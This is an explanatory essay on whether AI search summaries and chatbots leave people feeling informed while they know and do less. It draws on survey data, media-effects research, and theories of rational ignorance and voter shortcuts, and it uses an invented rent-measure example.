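# Do AI summaries leave people feeling informed while they understand and do less?

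## The claim and how it could be tested

An AI summary is a short passage in which a language model, a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text, condenses one or more sources. People can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for a summary, but summaries often appear even when no one asks for them. Google shows AI Overviews on many of its search result pages, Microsoft's Bing has a similar feature, and some news publishers attach AI-written bullet points to their articles. In each case, the reader can get an answer without opening the sources.

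Some critics think AI summaries leave people feeling informed while they understand less and do less. The worry is older than AI. In 1948 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the term *narcotizing dysfunction* for people mistaking knowledge of public problems for doing something about them. The general form of the worry is the substitution claim, that feeling informed takes the place of understanding or acting.

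### How many people see and use AI summaries

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults in late August 2026 how often they come across AI summaries in search results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% said at least sometimes and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. The share answering "extremely often" rose from 23% to 32%. Eddy cautions that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both.

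People who see a summary don't always read it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew asked about reading in February 2026, 60% of adults said they read the summaries in search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. In the August survey, 76% of adults under 30 saw summaries often, compared with 33% of those 65 and older, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026).

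Browsing records can be used to check what people remember. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, first described Pew's records from March 2025. A fuller paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), found that about 18% of Google searches in those records produced an AI Overview. At that rate, someone who searches ten times a day would see nearly two a day, which fits with many people answering "often". The figure is more than a year and a half old, and the share may well be higher now.

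Estimates of chatbot use vary with the question asked. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 49% of US adults ever use a chatbot, about a quarter use one daily, and about four in ten use one to search for information. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week. Growth over the three months between the polls is unlikely to explain the whole 16-point gap, and the difference in wording probably accounts for part of it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), which reports on a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, is closer to Pew, with 49% using standalone assistants weekly in the United States. Across the nine countries, 57% had seen or engaged with AI answers in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news.

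News and politics make up a small part of what people ask chatbots about. Haner (2026) reported in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never do and 1% prefer to get news that way. Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% had asked a chatbot for election information before the 2026 midterms. By contrast, Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten adults at least sometimes use search engines for news, and many of them do so to get more detail on a story or to verify it. If AI summaries affect what citizens know and do, the effect is therefore more likely to occur on the search page, where many people already go to look further.

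People use AI mostly because it is quick. In the Reuters Institute survey, 64% said getting a faster and easier answer was a main reason for using it, and 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Trust in AI summaries is moderate. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, from August 2025, 53% of those who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot. A year later, the share with at least some trust had risen to 58%, according to Plainspoke's account of the newer survey.

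Two further results come closer to the substitution claim. Gottfried and colleagues found that about three in ten US adults say chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% say chatbots hurt. Only half of adults use chatbots, so the three in ten are probably a majority of users. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users think they are growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Both results are self-reports, so they don't establish whether people are actually informed or have lost any ability that a test would detect.

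### Four links in the claim

The substitution claim joins several statements that a researcher would have to test separately:

- The summary raises the reader's *perceived knowledge*, meaning how much a person believes they know.
- The reader's *tested knowledge*, meaning how much a person can show they know on a quiz, an explanation or a task, is lower than it would have been without the summary.
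- The reader looks no further.
- The reader takes less *civic action*, which covers voting, contacting officials, attending, donating, volunteering or organising on a public matter.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a city is about to vote on a measure that caps rent increases at 3% a year, exempts buildings less than fifteen years old, and lets landlords reset the rent when a tenant leaves. A tenant who reads an accurate summary of the measure may both feel and be better informed. Another tenant learns less from the summary than they would have from an hour of searching, and knows it. Someone who only wanted the date of the vote finds it, closes the page, and loses nothing by not reading further.

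How much people do can also differ from how much they understand or how informed they feel. A tenant might read the whole measure, understand every clause and still not vote, which is closer to what Lazarsfeld and Merton described than any effect of short texts. Another tenant who knows half the facts but feels very confident may be the one who campaigns door to door.

Even if all four statements were true, the substitution claim would need more support, since "takes the place of" means that people stop looking, or stay at home, *because* they feel informed. People also stop reading for other reasons, such as boredom or lack of time. One way to isolate the effect of feeling informed would be to give everyone the same summary and a quiz about it, then tell a random half their scores. Those who had overrated themselves would now feel less informed but know about as much as before. If they went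 on to read more than equally overconfident people who weren't told their scores, feeling informed would be part of the reason people stop reading. Researchers could also follow participants for a few weeks and record whether they vote or sign a petition.

Browsing records alone cannot show whether AI summaries cause people to click less. Users in the Google data clicked on results about half as often when an AI Overview appeared, but the 2026 paper on those data makes no causal claim because its evidence is observational. Google shows overviews for only some searches, and a person who types a simple question may have had little reason to click anyway. A cleaner test would turn off overviews for a random group of users and change nothing else about their searches.

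### What counts as knowing

Researchers usually measure perceived knowledge by self-rating, and the form of the rating limits what they can conclude. If participants rate how informed they feel on a scale from 1 to 7, researchers can compare those ratings with each other but not with quiz scores, because the two have no common unit. Researchers can make a direct comparison by asking participants to predict how many of ten quiz questions they will answer correctly, then checking the prediction against the actual score.

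*Calibration* is how closely perceived knowledge matches tested knowledge. When people predict their scores in the same unit as the quiz, the simplest measure for one person is the expected score minus the actual score. A positive result means overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence, and zero perfect calibration. Group averages can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one person expects 8 and scores 4 while another expects 2 and scores 6, the expected and actual scores both average 5, so the pair looks perfectly calibrated even though each person was wrong by four questions. Averaging the sizes of the errors avoids this but doesn't show whether people tend to be overconfident or underconfident, so a good study reports both averages.

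Tested knowledge depends on the kind of question asked. For the rent measure, a recall question would ask for the size of the cap. An explanation question would ask why the city might exempt newer buildings, and a good answer would mention that developers may build less if they expect a cap on rents. An application question would describe a case that isn't in the text, such as a tenant who receives a 10% increase in a building finished eight years ago, and ask whether the measure protects them. It does not, because the building is new enough to be exempt. A reader whose summary mentioned the 3% cap but not the exemption would get the recall question right and the application question wrong.

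*Comprehension* is being able to explain, connect and apply information, not just recall it. Educators often order such abilities with Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, use it to sort research on AI and thinking, and they found both gains and losses at every level. They note that the taxonomy began as a teaching framework and is not a formal model of the mind. Still, it helps prevent the common mistake of treating a result about recall as a result about understanding.

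The choice of questions can also bias a study's results. Summary readers will do well if every question comes from the summary, but if the questions come from the full text, they will miss those about anything the model left out. Either quiz can be legitimate, but they measure different things, so readers of such studies need to know which one the researchers used.

### A ten-question example

In an invented example, three people take a ten-question quiz on the rent measure that mixes recall, explanation and application. One has spent some time searching the web, another has read an AI summary, and the third has read nothing. Each predicts their score before taking the quiz.

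| | Expected score | Actual score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the web | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Read an AI summary | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Read nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The summary reader feels less informed than the searcher but is still overconfident, and knows more than the person who read nothing. Any one of these could be a headline. The non-reader's row also shows that calibration is of little use on its own, since that person judges their own knowledge perfectly but has almost none.

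The summary's effect depends on the comparison group. Compared with web search, the summary lowers tested knowledge by three questions and perceived knowledge by one. Compared with reading nothing, it raises tested knowledge by two questions and perceived knowledge by four. In neither comparison does the summary reader both feel more informed and know less. Summary readers are overconfident by two questions in both comparisons, because searchers and non-readers both judge their own knowledge accurately.

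The right comparison depends on *displacement*, meaning what a person would have read or done without the summary. This varies from person to person, so the effect on a whole town is a mixture. If a share p of summary readers would otherwise have searched the web and the rest would have read nothing, the town's average score without the summary would have been 7p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 5p, and its average expected score would have been the same. With the summary, the average score is 4 and the average expected score is 6. The summary therefore lowers tested knowledge if p is above 0.4 and raises perceived knowledge if p is below 0.8.

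Between those two values, the town on average feels more informed and knows less. If half the readers would have searched, their average score drops from 4.5 to 4, while the average score they expect rises from 4.5 to 6. But no single resident both feels more informed and knows less, because the former searchers feel less informed than they would have after searching, and the former non-readers know more. An experiment that compared summaries only with web search, or only with nothing, would miss this pattern. The calculation assumes that both groups score 4 out of 10 after reading a summary, which real people would not.

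Nobody knows p precisely. In the Reuters Institute survey, people who use AI for information said they now use both news and search engines less, search engines by the wider margin, which suggests that summaries displace at least some searching. The amount probably varies with the subject, the person and the kind of search.

A summary can also be compared with the full text, which is the hardest standard for it to match. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. This is the relevant comparison for a student with assigned reading, who would otherwise have had to read the original. It matters much less for someone idly curious about a city ordinance, since few people read ordinances.

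One view of AI summaries is that feeling informed takes the place of acting. Another is that summaries inform people who would otherwise have read less. A third is that a group and its tools can hold knowledge between them. Psychologists study this idea as *transactive memory*, in which group members divide up what to remember and each knows who holds which knowledge. Supporters of the three views disagree about how much people learn from AI answers compared with web search or the full text, whether readers overrate what they know, and what students remember once they no longer have the assistant. They also disagree about whether people stop searching after reading a summary, and whether people who feel informed do less as citizens.

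## The view that feeling informed takes the place of acting

The Columbia sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton described narcotizing dysfunction in a few paragraphs of *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action* (1948), an essay mostly about other questions, such as whether the mass media had lowered public taste. Their argument is about people who follow the news closely, and it does not assume that those people are wrong about anything. Later writers added that people who feel informed may know little, and that the feeling of understanding something can make people stop looking into it. Little of this work concerns AI, but together it forms the case that AI summaries could leave people passive.

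### Lazarsfeld and Merton's argument

By the 1940s Americans were spending a growing share of their time on newspapers, magazines, films and radio. Lazarsfeld and Merton accepted that this had left the public better informed, but they suspected that it had also made many people politically inactive, partly because hours spent reading and listening can't be spent at meetings. They also thought that a flood of news tends to make people's concern with public problems shallow, and that this shallow concern can hide apathy because the person sounds interested.

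In the best-known part of their argument, Lazarsfeld and Merton imagined a citizen who reads about a problem, talks over what might be done, forms opinions, and counts this as taking part. "His social conscience remains spotlessly clean," they wrote, but by the time he has eaten dinner, heard his favourite programmes and finished his second newspaper, it is time for bed. They compared the media to a drug that works so well the addict doesn't notice the addiction. If they were right, researchers can't detect the effect by asking people whether the news has made them passive.

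Sociologists of the period called a consequence a "function" if it helped a society keep going and a "dysfunction" if it got in the way. Lazarsfeld and Merton called the effect a dysfunction because they assumed that a complex modern society is worse off when many of its people are politically inert. They did not think broadcasters or publishers intended it.

Lazarsfeld and Merton offered little evidence for this view. Their essay gives figures on cinema attendance, newspaper circulation and radio listening, but they pointed out that such figures cover supply and consumption, not effects. They did not compare the civic action of heavy and light listeners, or of the same people before and after they bought a radio. They thought the effect could hardly be doubted, and left its size for other researchers to measure.

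The essay also describes a case in which broadcasting led to organised action. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a national radio audience in the 1930s, built a large political following. Lazarsfeld and Merton attributed his success partly to local groups in which listeners met to discuss what they had heard. This suggests that the risk is greatest for people who take in the news alone. People who rely on AI summaries seem to be in that group, since *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a survey study of German internet users, describes AI use as a rather solitary experience at present.

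### The "news finds me" perception

In 1948 people had to buy a newspaper or switch on the radio to get news, but on social media it turns up between other posts whether or not they look for it. Gil de Zúñiga, Weeks and Ardèvol-Abreu (2017), in *Effects of the News-Finds-Me Perception in Communication*, proposed that some users develop a "news finds me" perception, the belief that they don't need to seek news because friends and online networks will keep them well informed.

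They tested the idea with a US panel, a survey that returns to the same people, and found that those who held the belief were less likely to use traditional news sources and knew less about politics over time. Gil de Zúñiga and Diehl (2019), in *News finds me perception and democracy*, used a nationally representative panel of 997 Americans and found that the belief was linked to lower political knowledge, less interest in politics and, indirectly, lower turnout. Unlike the citizen with two newspapers, who knew a great deal, people who feel informed in this way tend to know less. They may vote less because they know and care less about politics, not because reading has satisfied their conscience.

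Results from South Korea support only part of this. Park and Molla (2026), in *I Feel Informed?*, surveyed 2,058 internet users in August 2022 and reached 1,264 of them again in March 2023. People who often came across news by accident on social media in the first survey were more likely to hold the belief in the second (a correlation of 0.34) and rated their own political knowledge higher (0.23). Their quiz scores were no better or worse than other people's. Park and Molla had predicted that believers would score lower, but they did not. Believers in the US panel had used mainstream news less, but those in South Korea did not.

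Park and Molla's measures also make the gap between feeling and knowing hard to interpret. Perceived and tested knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, which they took as a sign of poor calibration. But the self-ratings covered matters such as primary elections and how the National Assembly works, while the quiz covered issues such as nuclear power and policy towards North Korea. Someone could know one set of topics well and the other badly, and rate their knowledge of both accurately. Some of the link between the belief and perceived knowledge may also come from overlapping questions, because one of the four statements used to measure the belief was that a person can be well informed without actively following the news, which is close to a self-rating of knowledge.

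### Experiments with news feeds

Researchers found gaps between perceived and tested knowledge well before social media. According to *Illusions of Knowledge* (Weber and Koehler, 2017), Adoni and Cohen reported in 1978 that television viewing correlated more strongly with how well people thought they understood the economy than with how well they actually understood it. Correlations cannot show that television caused the difference, so later researchers built artificial news feeds and assigned people to them at random.

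Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019), in *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, divided 990 Americans into three groups. One read a *Washington Post* article about a survey on genetically modified food. Another saw a mock Facebook feed with four article previews, including one for that article, and the third read nothing. Everyone then answered six factual questions and estimated how many they had got right. The table gives estimates for a person with an average appetite for strong emotion, a trait the researchers also measured.

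| | Expected score | Actual score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full article | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Saw previews in a feed | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Read nothing | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

People who saw the previews were overconfident, but less so than people who had read nothing. They learned a little and did not think they had learned more than that. The researchers stressed that, among people who saw the feed, those who most wanted strong emotions overestimated their score by about one question, while those who least wanted them judged it accurately. People who had read nothing overestimated theirs by about one question whatever their personality, so the previews seem to have made some people's estimates more accurate and left others' about the same. This is weaker support for the view than the paper's summary suggests, since the researchers write there that people who read only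 previews think they know more than they do.

Participants estimated their scores after seeing six questions, and hard questions can make a person feel less informed. Readers don't usually take a quiz after looking at their phones, so the feeling of being informed might last longer in ordinary life than in the study, which would favour the view.

Ruzzante, Cevolani and Panizza (2025), in *Scrolling to wisdom*, avoided this problem by asking for self-ratings before the quiz. They had 828 Italians rate their knowledge of six topics, including abortion, climate change and a feline virus. Two weeks later the participants scrolled through a mock feed with posts on two of the topics and rated all six again. Ratings rose for the topics in the feed and for most of the others, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The researchers suggest that answering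 questions in the first session may have made people more aware of the topics or led them to look things up. They also found that people overestimated their knowledge of most topics, but they compared a 0–100 rating with the share of quiz answers that were right, and the two have no common unit.

Other results are mixed. Ruzzante and colleagues describe an experiment by Schäfer (2020), *Illusion of knowledge through Facebook news?*, in which people who scrolled through many previews about artificial sweeteners felt more knowledgeable than people who saw two headlines, but their knowledge did not increase to match. *How Do We Know What We Know?*, a doctoral dissertation on learning about science from social media, includes a field experiment that compared social media with an email newsletter carrying the same information. The social media group learned less and rated themselves correspondingly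 lower. When the researcher got social media users to think harder about the posts, they learned as much as newsletter readers, but their self-ratings did not rise enough to reflect it. They underestimated their learning, while the view requires people to overestimate it.

Together, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that short news items generally make people feel they know more than they do. Such items may have this effect when many of them repeat one topic, or on people who like strong feelings. A feed preview is also a weak stand-in for an AI summary, because it is a sentence or two that people scroll past and looks like an advertisement for something longer.

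### Clarity as a signal to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* (2021) gives the fullest account of why a polished text might end a person's thinking. Nguyen starts from the fact that nobody can investigate everything. People deciding whom to vote for or what to buy face far more evidence than they could weigh, so they need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they often go by how they feel, continuing while they are confused and moving on once the matter seems clear.

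Nguyen argues that people can feel they understand something when they don't, and that this is unavoidable because confirming that they really understood would take the full investigation that the feeling lets them skip. A text or system of ideas that easily produces this feeling will therefore lead people to stop before they find its flaws. Its designer only has to make it feel clear for long enough that nobody looks further.

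To explain how someone could produce the feeling, Nguyen describes what real understanding is like. People who understand a subject see how its parts connect, and they can sort new cases, come up with explanations and pass them on. They enjoy the sense of things falling into place as they come to understand, and afterwards they have a feeling of ease and power. Nguyen thinks conspiracy theories give believers both feelings by letting them explain almost any event in terms of one hidden plot. The other main example is institutional scoring. Nguyen once worked at a university that coded students' test results as evidence for learning outcomes, then linked those outcomes to the goals of departments and of the university. Staff could see how everything connected, whether or not students had learned much.

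The university example matters for AI because nobody there set out to deceive. Nguyen compares such a system to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well, whatever the baker intends. In a later essay, Nguyen stresses that people have limited abilities and no safe alternative to shortcuts, so their mistakes need not come from laziness. Nie (2024) similarly argues in *The dark side of clarity* that the experience of clarity can itself compel belief in some cases.

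Nguyen calls the proposal a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The essay's best evidence comes from psychologists, who have found that people are more likely to accept a statement when it is familiar or when the typeface is easier to read. This shows that ease of processing affects what people believe, but not that it makes them stop inquiring.

Weber and Koehler gave 80 Germans either an easy or a difficult version of an invented news article. Those who enjoy hard thinking felt more politically competent after the easy version, as Nguyen's account would predict. Those who enjoy it less felt more competent after the difficult one, perhaps because getting through the technical terms made them feel they had learned something. The sample was small and recruited through social networks, but the result suggests that plain prose doesn't make everyone feel more informed. The dissertation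 on social media tested the stopping signal more directly by comparing groups to see whether feeling more knowledgeable about climate change affected how much related information people sought. It found no difference. Across individuals, those who felt more knowledgeable tended, if anything, to engage more with further information.

### How the argument applies to AI summaries

Suppose a tenant asks a search engine about the rent measure from the earlier example, and an AI summary appears above the links. The summary is fluent, so it is easy to follow and, on Nguyen's account, easy to accept. But it would be grammatical and orderly even if the model got the exemption for newer buildings wrong, so the tenant can tell little about its accuracy from how well it is written.

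The answer also looks complete. It begins with the point of the question and ends tidily, and the tenant can't tell from the summary alone that it leaves something out. An unfinished answer would prompt another search. Nguyen argues that openly vague language, such as a metaphor, usefully reminds people that they have more to find out, while a finished paragraph suggests that they don't.

Summaries can also hide disagreement. A page of search results might list a landlords' association next to a tenants' union, and a reader could see from the headlines alone that the measure is in dispute. A summary that merges the two into one even account removes that cue. Many summaries do report disputes explicitly, so whether the cue is lost depends on how the developer designed the system.

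Finally, the tenant has put in almost no effort. This can make the subject seem simpler than it is. It also means the tenant has had little practice connecting the facts, which would have produced much of the understanding.

Newspaper digests and television bulletins share most of these features. A newsreader is fluent, a bulletin ends as if the day's events were settled, and a digest often gives one editor's account of a dispute. AI tools have three newer features. An editor picks the subjects of a bulletin, whereas an AI summary answers the question a person has just asked, when they would otherwise have started looking. It can also cover subjects too small for any bulletin, such as one city's rent rules. And a chatbot will explain further on request, giving a reason or an example for anything within seconds. Nguyen describes that kind of ease as part of what understanding feels like, and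 a user might mistake the model's ability to explain for their own. Psychologists have run experiments on a similar mistake with search engines.

Lazarsfeld and Merton's argument that following the news leaves people no time for politics applies poorly to AI. People use AI summaries mainly because they are quick, so a summary should leave more time for a political meeting than an hour of reading would. A supporter of the view has to argue instead that summaries satisfy people's consciences and lead them to stop inquiring early.

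Chatbots also differ from social media because people have to ask them for information. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* raises the possibility that a convenient, personal answer could make people feel fully informed and see less need for other sources, much as the "news finds me" perception does. But the paper adds that people with little interest in politics are unlikely to type questions about it. In its survey, from the weeks before the 2024 European elections, 63.5% of the 608 respondents who used generative AI never used it for political information, which fits that expectation. Those who used it most for news drew on an average of 4.5 of six kinds of journalism, such as television and newspapers, compared with 3.0 among other AI users. The data cannot show what would have happened without AI, but they don't suggest that heavy users had given up on journalism. Search-page summaries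 could still have a different effect because they appear without anyone choosing to use AI.

### What would count against the view

Supporters of the view should expect several results that researchers can check:

- People who read a summary should feel about as informed as people who searched or read the full text, while knowing less. If their self-ratings fall along with their scores, as they did in the newsletter experiment, there is no false feeling to explain.
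- The feeling should cause the stopping. Given the same facts, readers of a smooth summary should look further less often than readers of one that is hesitant or shows the sources disagreeing. If both groups stop equally often, they are probably stopping because they have what they came for.
- The effect should be stronger in politics than in practical matters. Nguyen notes that people find out quickly when a theory of bridge-building is wrong, because the bridges fall down, while moral and political mistakes have no such test.
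- Summary readers should do less as citizens than similar people without summaries, particularly when they feel well informed. Equal or greater civic action would count against the 1948 argument even if readers were badly overconfident.

### The objection that informed people are the active ones

One difficulty for this view is that people who know more about politics are generally the ones who vote and take part. Feeling knowledgeable seems to help as well. Weber and Koehler point out that people who doubt their political competence tend to stay out of politics. Schäfer and Schemer's *Informed participation?* links social media news to participation through perceived knowledge, and newspapers and television to participation through actual knowledge. If feeling informed gets people to act, a summary that makes them feel informed might lead more of them to vote.

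Defenders of the view can reply that such correlations do not show what effect the extra information had. People who care about politics read more and do more about it, so comparing keen readers with indifferent non-readers mostly measures how much they care. Lazarsfeld and Merton's claim was about keen readers, who might have done even more if they had read fewer newspapers. To test that, researchers would have to change how much information people get and record what they do.

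The same reply weakens the evidence for the "news finds me" perception. People who aren't interested in politics may find it convenient to believe that important news will reach them. If so, their indifference explains both the belief and the low scores.

What researchers count as participation also matters. Lazarsfeld and Merton's citizen discussed the issues and had plenty of ideas about what should be done, so a survey that counts political talk as participation would record him as active. Their 1948 argument is therefore compatible with evidence that people who feel informed talk more about politics, but not with evidence that they vote, volunteer or attend meetings more than they otherwise would.

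## The view that summaries inform people who would otherwise read less

Supporters of a second view think few people are like the citizen Lazarsfeld and Merton imagined, who reads two newspapers a day. Someone who reads an AI summary of a ballot measure would usually have read nothing about it, or would have seen a headline or a short video in passing. Such glimpses teach little, as Anspach and colleagues found with previews in a news feed. On this view, a mostly accurate paragraph is better than what most people would have had. Its supporters can draw on about seventy years of work on why people know so little about politics and how they manage anyway.

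### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs set out the standard explanation in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He assumed that people do something only when they gain more from it than they give up. Getting informed mostly takes time, even when the material is free, and people benefit from it by making better decisions. But a vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, which almost never happens in a large electorate. People therefore gain almost nothing from studying how to vote, however much is at stake.

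Suppose 50,000 other people vote on the rent measure in the earlier example, and every result between 40% and 60% in favour is equally likely. Only one of the roughly 10,000 possible totals is a tie, so the tenant's vote has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result. Suppose also that the tenant gains $1,000 if the better side wins, and that an hour of reading has a 20% chance of moving their vote from the worse side to the better one. The expected return on that hour is $1,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.2, or two cents. If the tenant's time is worth $20 an hour, the reading costs a thousand times as much as it returns.

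At the same rate, two cents covers about four seconds of reading, so a two-minute summary isn't worth the time either. Downs made an exception for "free" information, such as talk with friends or the radio on the way to work, because people spend that time anyway. A summary at the top of a search page is nearly free in this sense if the tenant was only looking up the date of the vote, but one that the tenant has to request from a chatbot is not.

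Downs saw that everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, because parties would have to serve its interests. But each person gets that benefit whether or not they study politics, so each leaves the work to others. He thought studying made sense for people who enjoy it, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or the government.

The argument depends heavily on people being self-interested. If 20,000 tenants would each gain $1,000, a tenant who values other people's gains at a tenth of their own has an expected return of about $40 from the same hour of study, twice what the hour costs. Even a mildly public-spirited person therefore has good reason to study, and if many such people still don't, the cause must be something other than a low expected return, perhaps boredom. The argument about summaries depends more on the fact that people don't study than on the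 reason they don't.

### Voting well with little information

Other scholars have asked how much people need to know. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) that voters use what they know about a candidate as a person to guess how the candidate would govern. A campaign can stage such cues, but voters can pick them up with almost no effort. Downs had described party ideology similarly, as a sample that saves voters from comparing every policy.

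*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) tested the idea on a hard case, the five competing insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot. The campaigns spent more than $80 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, the ballot had 29 propositions, and the sponsors of the insurance measures included trial lawyers, the insurance industry and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The measures did not follow party lines, so voters could not just follow their party.

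The political scientist Arthur Lupia asked voters in an exit poll what the measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on each. He then compared badly informed voters with those who knew both. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each group's vote and the well-informed voters' vote.

| Measure | Sponsor | Badly informed, knew the industry's position | Badly informed, did not know it |
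|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103 | Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Voters who knew little beyond the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones. Lupia's scale somewhat overstated this match because it gave people credit for wrong options they had left blank, so some who skipped questions counted as well informed. Scoring only the options people ticked, with a penalty for wrong ones, widens the gaps between well-informed and poorly informed voters to between 3 and 8 points among those who knew the industry's position, but the gaps are still larger among those who did not, at 11 to 36 points. The poll did not assign this knowledge at random, though, so people who knew where the insurers stood may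 have differed in other ways too.

In *The Democratic Dilemma*, slides based on his book with Mathew McCubbins, Lupia (2004) calls a voter competent if they would have made the same choice with different or more information. This is a lower standard than comprehension. A tenant who can't explain why a rent measure exempts newer buildings, but knows that the tenants' union supports it, may vote the same way they would have after an hour of study.

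The slides also use Lupia and McCubbins's model to explain when shortcuts work. In the model, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if they share the listener's interests and lies if their interests are opposed. If nobody checks the advice or punishes lying, the listener should follow it only if the speaker is more likely than not to share their interests and might know something useful. At even odds, a lie is as likely as the truth, so the advice is worthless. Listeners can be persuaded just by believing that these conditions hold, but to choose well they generally also have to be right. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) showed that voters without the right cues can end up voting for the result they least want, which lets wealthy interests manipulate the outcome. In the California campaign, insurers gave money to groups that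 looked like consumer organisations.

This suggests that an AI summary could help voters a lot by naming a measure's supporters and opponents. A summary that accurately lists the clauses but omits who is behind the measure might raise a reader's quiz score but help them less in deciding how to vote.

### The monitorial citizen

In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, Schudson (1998), a historian of the American press, questioned whether citizens should be expected to be well informed. He pointed out that voters in the mid-nineteenth century needed little information, because they voted out of party loyalty and handed in ballots the party had printed. Reformers later introduced state-printed ballots and pushed voters to choose between policies. Turnout fell from 75–80% in the late nineteenth century to under 50% in the 1920s, and Schudson put much of the blame on these reforms. The reforms also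 gave states a new way to keep Black Americans and immigrants from voting, so loss of interest was not the only reason for the drop.

Schudson's alternative is the "monitorial" citizen, who scans the news for signs of trouble and acts when something needs attention. He compares this citizen to a parent at a swimming pool, who looks idle but is "poised for action if action is required". On this account, people are right to leave most public business to experts and institutions, much as they leave water purification to the water company. The headlines that critics of television complain about are then what citizens need first.

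AI summaries fit only part of Schudson's account. A summary on a search page appears after someone has typed a query, so it can't alert them to a problem they have never heard of, as headlines and friends do. It is useful once a tenant has heard that the city may change the rent rules and wants to know more. But that is also when a monitorial citizen is supposed to look closely, so a summary that led the tenant to stop there would do harm even by Schudson's undemanding standard.

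### How much news people read

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. It groups people by how often they get news and how interested they say they are. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of "casual users", who typically get news about once a week and have little or no interest in it, rose from 16% to 25%, while the share of "news lovers", the keenest group, fell from 29% to 22%. The share who said they were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% to just under 46% over the same period. In 2026, 42% said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017.

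AI can explain little of this decline. In a given week, 10% of people use chatbots for news, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 1% call AI their main source. Chatbots also appeal mostly to people who already follow the news, with 18% of news lovers using them for it, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes how they understand politics, and that most people will go on consuming little political news. They see more risk in AI making propaganda and surveillance cheaper for groups with few resources, and in states building their preferred account of events into the models. This is a forecast rather than a measured result, but it depends on how much people want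 political news, so better models would not refute it unless they also made people want more.

If AI mostly reinforces habits, though, it may do little for the people whom summaries are supposed to help. Keen readers will ask most of the questions and learn most from the answers, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. People who intend to use chatbots for politics may also not follow through. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of registered voters planned in May to seek political information from chatbots, while Van Green's survey for Pew found that only 8% of adults had asked one about the midterms. Summaries on search pages are more likely to reach people who read less, since Reed found that most US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. Google mostly leaves AI Overviews off searches for breaking news but shows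 them for background questions, such as a voter's search about a ballot measure.

### Whether summaries add reading or replace it

If this view is right, people who read little should know more with summaries than without them, and should read no less of anything else. Any loss should be modest and limited to the small group who would otherwise have read a lot. In practical decisions such as voting, summary readers should mostly make the same choices as people who studied the subject.

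Defenders of the substitution claim can reply that the people who use AI most for news already read the most. News lovers make up 38% of those who use chatbots for news, but 22% of the whole survey. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 publishers' sites also fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. If summaries caused part of that fall, they kept away people who would otherwise have opened a page, though some of those visits may have lasted only a few seconds.

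Chatbot users' own reports are less alarming for publishers. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, close to the 44% for search engines. Among those who click, 51% of chatbot users and 59% of search users said they do so for more detail. The lower figure for chatbots may mean that the chatbot's answer had already given some users enough. The institute warns that people may not report their own clicking accurately.

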